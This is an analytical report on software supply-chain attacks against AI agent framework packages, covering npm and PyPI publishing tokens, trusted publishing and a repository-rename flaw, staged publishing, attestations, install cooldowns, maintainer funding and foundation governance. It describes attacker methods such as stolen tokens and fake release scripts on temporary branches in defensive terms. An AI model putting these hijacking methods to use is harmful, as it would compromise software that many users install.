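Login checks offer little protection if the attacker controls the maintainer's computer. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that the axios maintainer had two-factor login switched on. The attackers controlled his machine, so they could bypass any check that ran on it. A hardware key is harder to misuse remotely, but malware can wait until the owner has logged in and then use the open session.

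The attackers keep looking for such machines. A Node.js maintainer they approached writes in Adventures in Nodeland that the same campaign targeted the people behind Lodash, dotenv and Express, all very widely used packages.

### Publishing tokens

Nobody is present during an automated build to type a two-factor code, so registries let the build upload with a token instead. Maintainers can set how strict npm is for each package, according to npm's documentation. One setting requires two-factor login but lets a token with a "bypass" option publish without it. A stricter setting blocks these tokens and requires a person to confirm the upload. Mastra's packages accepted bypass tokens, so the attacker needed only the token to publish.

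GitHub, which runs npm, has been restricting npm tokens. Since 5 November 2025, new tokens that can publish have required a second factor unless the maintainer chooses to bypass it, and none can last more than 90 days (*npm security update*, 2025). On 9 December, GitHub cancelled all classic tokens, an older type without these limits (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). People who publish by hand now get login sessions that last two hours.

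Bypass tokens have not been able to manage accounts since the summer of 2026. GitHub plans to stop them from publishing directly starting in January 2027, when they will only be able to submit a release for a person to approve.

*npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) describes the end of the old tokens as a rocky migration that disrupted maintainers' work. The 90-day limit also helps less than it seems to. Expiry removes forgotten tokens, but the attacker who used Cline's token did so eight days after the leak became public.

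The limit on token lifetimes slightly favours Mastra's report that the attacker used a current employee's account over outside researchers' conclusion that it was a former contributor's. The OpenJS Foundation explains that npm shortened the life of all older publishing tokens so that they expired by 3 February 2026. If that applied here, the token used on 17 June must date from 19 March or later. A current employee could easily have had a token that new. If the account belonged to someone who had left, the attacker probably created the token after breaking in.

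### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how it works on npm:

1. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which release script may publish the package.
2. When the script runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token naming the repository and the script.
3. npm compares this information with the maintainer's setting.
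4. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

With trusted publishing, the build system's stored secrets include no publishing token for a thief to steal. According to PyPI, more than 50,000 of its projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and it accounted for just over 20% of the files uploaded that year.

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025. In April 2026 it added support for CircleCI, another build service, and in September it let each package have several trusted publishing settings. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), some maintainers had previously kept a long-lived token for releases that one setting could not cover. InfoQ (2026) describes use of the feature as uneven, because maintainers have to choose it.

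Setting up trusted publishing does not necessarily block other ways to upload. Mastra normally published this way, but npm also accepted the attacker's token. After the axios attack, an axios contributor pointed out that npm had no option to accept only trusted publishing, whereas crates.io, the Rust registry, did.

Attackers then target the approved build system. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published more than 30 malicious npm packages belonging to Red Hat. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker controlled a maintainer's GitHub account and used it to run a fake release script from temporary branches, which are separate lines of work in a repository. npm checks the repository and the script's file name but not the branch, so it accepted the packages. The attacker never touched the protected main branch, which accepts only reviewed changes.

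Maintainers can close this gap with a GitHub setting called an environment, which limits publishing to chosen branches. BoostSecurity infers from the attacker's success that Red Hat had not required one. PyPI uses the same publishing model, and the restriction is optional on both registries. Adnan Khan, the researcher who reported Cline's weakness, remarked that this model makes GitHub tokens the new npm tokens. LiteLLM's October attacker, for example, used stolen GitHub tokens to start and approve the release.

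GitHub says that from 2 December 2026 its build service blocks the type of trigger that let strangers' pull requests run with a project's privileges. The block applies by default in all public repositories.

### The flaw disclosed in October 2026

Researchers at Bloom Security found that an attacker could sometimes use trusted publishing without stealing anything. npm recorded the approved repository by its name. If the owner later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old name and inherit the right to publish. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and included it in the identity token, but npm did not check it.

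Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. It tested the attack only on packages it controlled. GitHub retires the names of some heavily copied repositories, and Bloom's count excludes those names.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that a package was exposed only if nobody had ever published it from the approved repository. The people at risk had therefore set up the safer publishing method but never used it, which left them worse off than if they had not set it up.

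Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says it received its last reply on 8 July and that six later messages went unanswered. The fix came on 2 October, 118 days after the report, and the public learned of the flaw on 13 October. A new trusted publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless someone publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent number. Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether it also did this for settings that maintainers had already used. A Bloom researcher said nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

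### Approval before release

Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds an uploaded release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*). An attacker who controls only the build system can add releases to the queue but can't make them public. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat attack. It would probably have helped less in the axios attack, where the attackers had access to the computer of someone entitled to approve releases.

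Under the September change, every trusted publishing setting can submit releases for approval, but maintainers must opt in to publish without approval. GitHub recommends leaving that option off. Few Python frameworks can benefit yet, because PyPI has no equivalent. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) mentions a planned feature, "Staged Previews", which awaits a formal standard. Until PyPI adds this feature, projects such as LiteLLM have to put the approval step in their own release systems, where an attacker may be able to reach it.

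### Provenance attestations

When an approved system builds a release, it can also produce a provenance attestation, a signed record that names the repository, the exact version of the source code, the script and the branch. PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations automatically, according to Sigstore, the project that provides the signing service. PyPI refuses an attestation if it cannot verify the signature (PyPI, 2024). In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation, not far below the share that used trusted publishing.

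An attestation helps only if someone notices when it is missing or wrong. All of Mastra's genuine releases carried attestations, and the security company Chainguard calls them a reliable sign of a legitimate Mastra release in *@mastra npm scope takeover*. Neither npm nor users' installers required one, so the malicious versions installed normally. According to GitHub, researchers already investigate when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, and Microsoft noticed the Mastra attack in much this way.

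A missing attestation would not have warned users of Microsoft's own agent-framework, because the clean version 1.26.0 lacked one too. According to SafeDep, every release from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 came as two files, whereas each malicious release came as one. The installable file also grew from 6,681 bytes to 10,402. A scanner can detect such differences, but an honest maintainer could also cause them by changing the build.

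A valid attestation does not show that a release is safe. The malicious Red Hat packages had genuine attestations that named the temporary branches in plain text, but nothing in the publishing process checked the branch. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance. Users therefore need to check that the attestation names the repository and branch the project normally releases from. BoostSecurity wants verification tools to show the branch and whether the project protects it.

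### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical file, so a reviewer can rebuild a release and compare it with the file on the registry. Unlike an attestation, this check does not require trust in the project's build system. It would expose an upload that matches nothing in the repository, as happened at axios, Mastra and agent-framework, but not a backdoor that a maintainer had merged into the source.

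Most completed rebuilds matched in Solarin and colleagues' test, which suggests many packages could already pass a rebuild check. But a registry that blocked every mismatch would reject many honest releases.

After the March attack, LiteLLM did a simpler version of this check to find out which old versions were safe. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the team compared the contents of 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images with the matching source code, and all 40 matched. The same comparison would have flagged the two malicious versions, which the attackers had uploaded without using the project's build system. In October the attacker altered the release system itself, so a rebuild that used the altered scripts might have reproduced the malicious file.

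### What a cooldown would have caught

A cooldown makes an installer ignore any release that has not been public for a set time, so the user gets the newest version that is old enough. npm has had this setting since early 2026 (Socket, 2026). Since version 26.1, pip has also accepted a delay in days. In July 2026, GitHub added a three-day cooldown to Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies.

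The table shows how long each malicious release was available and how much of that time would have remained after seven days.

| Release | Time available | Remaining after a seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, each version | Roughly half an hour | None |
| LiteLLM in October, on PyPI | 1 hour 43 minutes | None |
| LiteLLM in March | 2 hours 32 minutes | None |
| axios | About 3 hours | None |
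| Mastra | Up to 6 hours | None |
| Cline | About 8 hours | None |
| Red Hat | At most 11 hours | None |
| xz 5.6.0 | 34 days | 27 days |
| event-stream's malicious dependency | 52 days | 45 days |
| Essential Plugin | 242 days | 235 days |

A seven-day delay is about 15 times as long as the slowest of the seven hijackings took to end. A one-day delay would have outlasted all seven, which supports Vanderlee and Carrera's advice to wait at least 24 hours. No case in the table lasted between 11 hours and 34 days, so these records can't show whether seven days is better than one or three. Longer delays mainly protect against slow responses, such as those over a weekend. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but a few took up to four days. These times start when someone reports the malware, which may be well after its upload.

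A delay would have had to last at least five weeks to protect users from the xz compromise, and nearly eight weeks for event-stream. Few users would accept delays that long for every package.

A delay set in Dependabot covers the updates it proposes but does not stop a person or an AI agent from installing the latest version directly. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. These figures come from Bloom's own customers and exclude dependencies. Nobody reviews most of those choices one by one, so the delay has to be in the installer's settings. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that some outdated installers silently ignore the delay setting.

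A cooldown also assumes that a release won't change after the waiting period. Until July 2026, anyone who could publish to a PyPI project could add a new file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and says it knows of no attack that used this method. Vanderlee and Carrera cite LiteLLM as an example of one, but the attackers there published new versions.

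### Objections to waiting

A cooldown also delays security fixes. A company that waits a week to install a fix remains open to attack for that week, and anyone can study the published fix to learn what was wrong. Dependabot exempts security updates from the cooldown and proposes them at once. But this works only for flaws that someone has labelled as security problems, and a cooldown set in the installer may have no such exemption.

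How much a delay matters also depends on how quickly a project would otherwise update. Zahan and Williams found that two groups of npm projects differed by about 75 days in how long they took to update vulnerable dependencies. For the slower group, waiting another three days or even a week makes little difference. The delay matters more for a team that normally installs fixes within hours, and that team should override it when it learns of a serious flaw.

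The other objection is that if every user waited seven days, nobody would run the new release in that time, and users would find its problems a week later. This is a serious problem with attacks like the one on xz. Freund noticed that backdoor because he was running it, and a warning on a developer's screen led to the discovery of the one in event-stream.

It matters less for the 2026 hijackings, because security companies examine new releases without waiting for customers to install them. Automated monitoring at SafeDep and Microsoft detected the agent-framework and Mastra attacks within minutes. But users raised the alarm about axios, so scanners do not always detect an attack first. Some people still need to install early, preferably on test machines that hold no credentials. Linux distributions already work this way, and it was people running their development versions who noticed the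 problems with xz.

Since 28 July 2026, npm has also scanned every new release before anyone can install it, which usually takes about five minutes. npm then publishes the release, holds it for human review or blocks it, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but notes that GitHub's existing detection left hundreds of malicious packages online every day. Earlier scanning helps only with malware that the scanner can recognise, so an attacker who spent two years preparing a backdoor would probably test it against such tools first.

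## Surveys and spending records: paying maintainers

Registry controls do little against an attacker whom a tired maintainer has willingly put in charge. The usual proposal for preventing such handovers is to pay maintainers. Proponents argue that unpaid maintainers work late at night, burn out, give in to complaints and have no time to check newcomers who offer to help. Their standard example is Lasse Collin, who called xz an unpaid hobby project. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes an industry meeting where participants discussed economic support for maintainers as a way to prevent another attack like the one on xz.

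Surveys support the first part of this argument fairly well. There is less evidence on whether pay changes how maintainers treat newcomers, and none of the funding programmes described below has reported whether attackers hijack funded projects less often.

### How many maintainers are unpaid

Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of corporate customers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. It found that 60% were unpaid, the same share as in its previous survey (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*).

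The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open source, surveyed more than 500 maintainers the same year. Its *What open source maintainers shared with us* reports that 33% were unpaid but wanted pay, and about 30% earned too little from the work to live on. Later summaries, including GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*, say that a third receive no pay at all, which leaves out unpaid maintainers who are content to work for free. Including them, the unpaid share could be anywhere from 33% to about 70%, so the two surveys may not conflict.

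Neither sample was random. According to Swillus's *Open Source Maintainer Fellowship Survey*, the agency published an open call and asked readers to pass it on to maintainers they knew. The agency planned to use the answers to design a paid fellowship, so people who wanted pay had an extra reason to reply. Tidelift's survey probably has the opposite bias, because it included maintainers whom Tidelift itself supported, according to heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit*.

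A third of respondents to the agency's survey were their project's only maintainer, which may matter more for security than pay does. Companies run most of the popular agent frameworks, so these figures apply more to the smaller packages that the frameworks install.

### Burnout and time

In Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, Grams reports that 22% of maintainers in a survey Tidelift ran in late 2022 had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. These figures still circulate as if they were new. More than half of respondents have given one of these two answers year after year.

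| Reason for quitting or considering it | Share |
|---|---|
| Other priorities in life and work | 54% |
| Loss of interest | 51% |
| Burnout | 44% |
| Too little pay to be worthwhile | 38% |

Pay could ease the first and last of these, and perhaps burnout, but it is unlikely to restore a maintainer's lost interest. Dominic Tarr had lost interest in event-stream, and Collin mentioned his mental health before his lack of pay.

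A maintainer's departure is itself a risk, because the project then needs a successor and few people compete for the job. In a survey, one in five maintainers had already quit a project, which suggests that such handovers are common, though most are presumably honest.

Miranda Heath, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied burnout among open source developers for the Open Source Pledge, a campaign that asks companies to pay maintainers. She argues that burnout becomes more likely when work demands more energy than a person has the resources to replace. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* reports that she reviewed academic literature and 57 texts from the community and talked to seven developers. The software company Sentry paid for the research. Her account helps explain how burnout develops, but seven conversations cannot show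 how common it is. None of this research tests whether burnt-out maintainers admit strangers more readily, the step on which the argument most depends. The evidence that they do comes mainly from xz and event-stream, the cases that inspired the argument.

The claim that maintainers lack time is easier to document. Maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey were spending about three times as much time on security as in earlier years, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive. AI tools have since added to the load. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the OpenSSL team went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May 2026, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

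Many of these reports are now correct, so maintainers can't ignore them. AI companies are offering free help, but people have to check that too. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which its staff had managed to review about 6,000. Volunteers who spend hours sorting reports have less time to read newcomers' code.

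### Trust after xz

Tidelift also asked maintainers how the xz attack had affected them. Grams's *In the wake of the xz utils hack* reports that 88% already knew about the attack. Those maintainers then said whether they agreed with three statements.

| Statement about the effect of xz | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Less trusting of outsiders' pull requests, or feel a need to vet them more | 66% |
| Less trusting of co-maintainers' contributions, or feel a need to vet them more | 37% |
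| More personal stress | 27% |

Maintainers' caution is aimed mostly at the wrong people. Jia Tan was a co-maintainer of xz when the backdoor went in, yet two-thirds of the maintainers who answered had not become warier of their own co-maintainers. One wrote that their co-maintainers had been around longer than the xz operation lasted, which is a reasonable answer for some projects.

Each of the first two statements also combines a feeling with an intention, so someone could agree without changing their behavior. Another respondent wanted more vetting but feared it would scare contributors away: "I cannot afford to be pushing people away." The funding argument describes this position, which involves a shortage of helpers as much as of money.

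### What pay changes

Tidelift reported that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to adopt important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift's business was paying maintainers for such practices, so it had an interest in the result, and some respondents may have adopted them because Tidelift paid them to. Successful projects also attract money and careful people, which could explain part of the difference.

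In *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), Laia Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, tried to isolate the effect of funding on projects. She used the generalised synthetic control method, which uses the history of similar unfunded projects to estimate how each funded project would have developed without the grant. The difference between that estimate and what happened is the estimated effect of the funding.

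Grants from the agency's main programme increased the number of commits, pull requests and new issues, but had no significant effect on the number of contributors, releases or closed issues. Domenech Burin concludes that the grants increase the output of a project's existing developers. That is a benefit, but a project with one maintainer would probably still have only one afterwards, with more pull requests to read. Domenech Burin works for the funder, which makes the findings of no effect more credible.

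The evidence for smaller payments is weaker. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that donations do not consistently lead to more development. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) cites one study in which developers with sponsors were more active, but calls the effects of such payments understudied. All of this research measures activity, which an attacker trying to win a project's trust also raises.

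### What the programmes bought

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, pays for security work at foundations, registries and individual projects. The project's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* reports its 2025 spending. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which began in November 2024, gives each project $10,000 and three weeks of training, with further check-ins over a year.

| Programme | Amount | What it paid for |
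|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega, 2025 | Over $7 million | Security engineers at foundations (over $3.5 million), more than 60 audits ($1.25 million), package registries ($1.75 million) |
| GitHub's fund, four sessions to August 2026 | About $1.9 million | Training and grants for 188 projects |
| Sovereign Tech Fellowship, 2025 | No figure | Direct pay for six maintainers |
| Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | Security of Python and PyPI |
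| AI and cloud companies' grant to the Linux Foundation, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Mainly help with finding and fixing flaws using AI |

OpenSSF (2026) puts Alpha-Omega's 2025 spending at $5.8 million, perhaps because it counts only some kinds of grant.

The $12.5 million came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Alpha-Omega, which manages the money with OpenSSF, wants to bring advanced AI security tools to at least 10,000 critical projects. That is at most $1,250 per project, enough for access to tools but not for a salary. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams.

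Some of Alpha-Omega's money pays for people. *SEIRs* describes 26 security engineers whom Alpha-Omega has placed in 11 open source communities since May 2026. They check incoming reports, help write fixes and respond to emergencies, and the one at Node.js also handles supply chain attacks. Based on two-week surveys, the programme projects that they will process about 7,300 findings in six months. Its list of communities does not include Python, the language of most of the frameworks discussed here, though the Python Software Foundation says Anthropic's gift will fund work to protect PyPI's users from supply chain attacks.

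GitHub's fund included the agent projects AutoGPT and CAMEL-AI in its first two sessions, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*, and LangChain and OpenClaw in its fourth, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* (2026). OpenClaw's maintainers wrote an incident response plan and audited their automated jobs.

The fund also supported packages that frameworks depend on, such as FastAPI, aiohttp and urllib3. A maintainer of charset-normalizer, a text-handling package with about 20 million downloads a day, made his account harder to take over by replacing text-message login codes with passkeys, which resist phishing. He also turned on scanning for leaked secrets and fixed risky automated jobs. Alpha-Omega has separately supported security reviews of urllib3 and of requests, another common dependency. GitHub does not list pydantic,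 which most Python agent frameworks require, in any of the fund's sessions.

After two sessions, GitHub concluded that the three-week time limit mattered more than the money. It values the grant at about $500 an hour for 20 hours of work, and several maintainers said a longer programme would have been too much. The fund therefore pays for a short period of security work but doesn't free anyone from a day job, which would be the remedy if the problem is exhausted volunteers. The German fellowship comes much closer to doing that. It paid its six maintainers throughout 2025, according to Sovereign Tech Agency's *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*.

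### Fewer compromises?

The programmes count outputs such as audits, advisories, engineers and fixes. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reported 191 newly published vulnerabilities and more than 600 leaked secrets that projects had found and dealt with by early 2026. The leaked secrets are the most relevant to maintainer compromise, because a key left in a public file eventually gave an attacker control of LiteLLM's releases. GitHub does not say how many of these secrets could have been used to publish a package.

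None of the packages in the six agent-related hijackings of 2026 appears among the fund's participants, but this is not evidence that the training works. If attackers hijacked 20 of the 10,000 most important packages in a year, chance alone would put fewer than one of them, on average, among 188 participants. A fair test would compare account takeovers over several years between participants and similar projects that applied but were not accepted. GitHub has the application records to do this.

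Five of the six hijackings hit software that companies pay staff to maintain, and at least one of those companies, Microsoft, had plenty of money. Companies run most of the frameworks an attacker would want, so this doesn't show that pay is useless, only that it is not enough. The attackers used stolen tokens, an uncancelled key and a deceived employee, and paying maintainers prevents none of these. Paid staff also work under pressure, as LiteLLM's engineers did when they relaxed their approval rule.

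Funding is more likely to reduce the risks that begin with a maintainer who wants to stop. The Essential Plugin sale is the clearest link between money and compromise, because the owners sold to a stranger after their revenue had fallen. A spammer had earlier bought another WordPress plugin for $15,000, and a grant the size of GitHub's might have kept its owner maintaining it for a while. The same grant would have been far below the six-figure price of Essential Plugin.

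A grant can also go to the wrong person. By 2023, Jia Tan was doing much of the work on xz and would have looked like an excellent candidate. Hiring someone or funding them as a fellow for a year at least requires a contract with an identifiable person, although people with false identities can sign contracts too. Paying for a second maintainer would do more than paying the first one extra, provided that the funder or a foundation helps choose that person rather than accepting whoever volunteers.

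### Paying people or paying for shared services

Money spent on a registry benefits every project that publishes there. *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (Alpha-Omega, 2025) describes how Alpha-Omega's grants helped the Rust Foundation add trusted publishing to crates.io. *Strengthening Rust Security with Alpha-Omega* (Rust Foundation, 2025) reports that the foundation now traces the origin of every package published on crates.io.

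The $1.75 million that Alpha-Omega spent on registries in 2025 would have funded $10,000 grants to individual maintainers of 175 projects, whereas more than 50,000 PyPI projects already use trusted publishing. If a registry switches shared controls on by default, they also protect projects whose maintainers have never heard of a funding programme. Registry work looks like a better use of money than individual grants for preventing account takeover, which accounts for most of the known attacks on agent packages.

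Lack of money is only one obstacle. When attackers hijacked axios, npm had no option to accept releases only through trusted publishing, even though npm's owner, GitHub, belongs to Microsoft. PyPI, run by a nonprofit, has a stronger claim on donors, but it still has no way to hold a release until a person approves it.

Funding package registries does little to prevent long-term social engineering. Preventing it takes a second person with time to review changes in the small packages beneath the frameworks, and 175 grants could help a lot if funders chose those packages carefully. Both registries and reviewers need funding every year. Alpha-Omega renewed its engineers for only another six months, and the groups that run PyPI, crates.io and several other registries have jointly asked the companies that depend on them to help pay the running costs, according to OpenSSF.

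## Institutional records: what foundations do and do not protect

If a funder pays for a second maintainer, someone still has to choose that person and decide what they may do. A software foundation, usually a nonprofit, can give those decisions to a group and can own what a project needs to continue if its founder leaves. Many foundations publish their rules, but it is harder for outsiders to see how closely people follow them.

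### What a foundation can own

A foundation doesn't need to own the source code, because an open source licence lets anyone copy it. Contributors to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for instance, keep the copyright in their work. Control of the project's name matters more. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) argues that open governance depends on neutral control of a project's trademark, and that ownership by one company creates an imbalance.

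LF AI & Data is the Linux Foundation's group for AI and data projects. According to its *Technical Project Getting Started Checklist*, a new project normally transfers its trademark, website domain, social media accounts and GitHub repository. The list does not include PyPI or npm accounts. A foundation could therefore revoke a maintainer's commit rights without removing their ability to publish packages.

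If a foundation had held polyfill.io's domain and GitHub account, the buyer would have had to persuade the foundation to transfer them. But the previous owner would first have had to give them to the foundation, which people who hope to sell are unlikely to do.

Foundations usually leave daily decisions to the projects. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, handles a project's infrastructure and publicity while the project's own team keeps doing the work. NeoNephos Foundation's *Project Lifecycle Policy* gives each project a steering committee and lets the project define how the committee operates. Users can tell little from foundation membership about who can merge or publish, so they have to read the project's own rules.

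### Three votes for a release

The Apache Software Foundation is stricter. A committee runs each of its projects, and the foundation's *Release Policy* calls an official release an "act of the Foundation". Only committee members have binding votes, and a release needs at least three binding votes in favour and more votes for than against.

According to the Apache Software Foundation's voting page, one binding vote against a code change can block it, but nobody can veto a release. New projects in the foundation's Incubator must win a second release vote among people who oversee the Incubator as a whole.

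| Decision | Apache project | Company-owned framework | Single-owner project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a release | At least three committee members | Whoever the company authorises | The owner |
| Admit a maintainer | The project's committee | The company | The owner |
| Replace a leader who leaves | The rest of the committee carries on | The company appoints someone, or sells | Nobody, unless the owner arranged it |

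Under Apache's rule, LiteLLM's October attacker would have needed a third person's vote as well as the two engineers' tokens. The malicious xz releases, which Jia Tan built and signed alone, would have needed three people's votes. The voters would have found the extra code only if at least one of them had compared the release files with the repository.

xz had only two maintainers, so it could not have met Apache's rule for releases, and neither could many of the small packages that agent frameworks depend on. The rule suits projects that already have several active maintainers.

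The vote also does not cover everything users install. *Release Voting*, an unofficial manual for the Apache Tez project, explains that only source files count as official Apache releases. Prebuilt registry packages and container images are "convenience artifacts" that the committee may also publish. A Python developer who installs an Apache project from PyPI gets a convenience artifact. PyPI does not check whether a vote took place, so someone with a stolen publishing token could publish a package without one.

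### Who governs agent frameworks and protocols

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, with MCP from Anthropic, goose from Block and AGENTS.md from OpenAI as its founding projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A hijacker would gain much less from AGENTS.md, a format for written instructions to coding agents, than from goose, an AI agent that users install and run.

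By December 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation hosted ten projects, none of them among the frameworks that most developers use to build agents. Of the ten tools compared earlier for exposure, only the two MCP development kits belong to the foundation. OpenClaw has its own foundation. LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, CrewAI, Mastra, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework remain with companies.

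A company can act faster than a committee because it can remove an employee's access without a vote. But it doesn't have to tell users who can publish, why it added someone or how it checks its staff. When a new account appeared among the publishers of Microsoft's agent-framework, outsiders had no rule or public record showing whether the account belonged there. Under a system with public nominations, they could at least have looked for the account's nomination.

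Member companies pay for the Agentic AI Foundation and have a formal say in running it. The foundation's *Members* page lists Platinum membership at $350,000 with a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board, and none of the eight Platinum memberships is available. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, reports that each Platinum member also has a representative on the Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services.

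Robertson (2026) compared nine foundations in *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?* and found that only two give sponsors board seats by rule.

Funding the Agentic AI Foundation gives influence over strategy, budget and the choice of projects, but no right to merge code. Model Context Protocol's governance page reserves no seats for companies, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. The governance file for goose also gives membership to individuals. The goose Core Maintainers run releases, appoint other maintainers and have full write access to the repositories.

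Employers still matter in practice. Nalley identifies MCP maintainers who work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026) announced a new Core Maintainer from Amazon Web Services. If one of these companies reassigned its maintainers, they would keep their titles but might have no time to review anything.

### How MCP admits and removes people

Model Context Protocol's *Contributor ladder* is the most detailed set of published rules among the agent projects discussed here. The times in the table are minimums, but Core Maintainers can make exceptions if they give written reasons.

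| Role | Minimum time | Who decides | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 2–3 months of activity | Two sponsors from different organisations, or one Core or Lead Maintainer, if no Member objects within 7 days | Sort bug reports and proposals |
| Maintainer | 6 months as a Member | Core Maintainers, after one sponsor supports the nomination | Merge changes in one area |
| Core Maintainer | 6 months as a Maintainer or equivalent | Lead Maintainers | Administer all repositories |
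| Lead Maintainer | No route except succession | Remaining Lead Maintainers, or Core Maintainers if there are none | Veto any decision and administer all infrastructure |

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Contributor Ladder* explained that minimum times protect the project from "rapid privilege escalation". A newcomer needs at least eight months to get merge rights. That would deter an attacker like right9ctrl, who completed the event-stream attack in two months. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had commit rights about 14 months after the first patch. MCP counts all kinds of work equally towards promotion, including documentation, which was among Jia Tan's largest contributions.

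Under the contributor ladder, Jia Tan would have had to persuade more people. A nomination is public, anyone can comment on it for a week, and the Core Maintainers approve new Maintainers. Complaints from two strangers would have reached a group instead of one exhausted volunteer. The strangers also could not have sponsored anyone without first becoming Members.

Lead Maintainers are the weak point. They can appoint Core Maintainers directly and act alone where others need several approvals, so an attacker with a Lead Maintainer's account could bypass much of the ladder. The two Lead Maintainers in late 2026 were David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Since Delimarsky's appointment in April, either could step in if the other lost an account, which the second maintainer at axios could not do.

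MCP's Lead Maintainers serve for life. If one leaves, the others choose a successor, and if none remain, the Core Maintainers elect one within 30 days. Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP belongs to. An outsider who won over the Lead Maintainers could not change the rules without that support and approval.

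MCP also lets Core Maintainers retire a Maintainer who has not contributed for six months, which ends the person's merge rights. Anyone who returns has to repeat the security training. If Snyk and SafeDep are right that Mastra's attacker used a former contributor's dormant account, a rule like MCP's would have prompted a review about ten months earlier.

But the Mastra attacker needed publishing rights, and neither MCP's governance page nor its contributor ladder mentions PyPI or npm. Elected release managers coordinate publication, and Core Maintainers make sure those managers have the access they need. Lead Maintainers administer "all project infrastructure", which may include the registry accounts. The rules don't require anyone to remove a retired Maintainer from a package's list of publishers.

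The July ladder had a table of deadlines for emergencies. A technical disagreement could wait five business days, while a security problem went immediately to a Core Maintainer and then to a Lead Maintainer. Neither version of the ladder covers an emergency in which the Lead Maintainer's own account is the problem. In that case, the project would need someone whom PyPI and npm already recognise as its representative. A foundation's staff could fill that role if the registries knew them.

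### OpenClaw's own foundation

OpenClaw grew from one person's weekend project into a global one in a few months. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported in February that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support.

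The OpenClaw Foundation opened in July 2026 as an American nonprofit with ten named staff, six of them engineers. OpenClaw's announcement compares the foundation's role to that of the organisations behind Linux and Apache, but it also says that "Peter [Steinberger] keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". It includes no rule for replacing him or for admitting and removing maintainers.

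OpenClaw now has paid staff and a legal body that could outlast its founder's involvement, but one person still has the final say. That person works for OpenAI, a major donor to the foundation. Support from other organisations somewhat reduces its dependence on OpenAI. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, Tencent has added full-time maintainers, and Red Hat employs a core maintainer and became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

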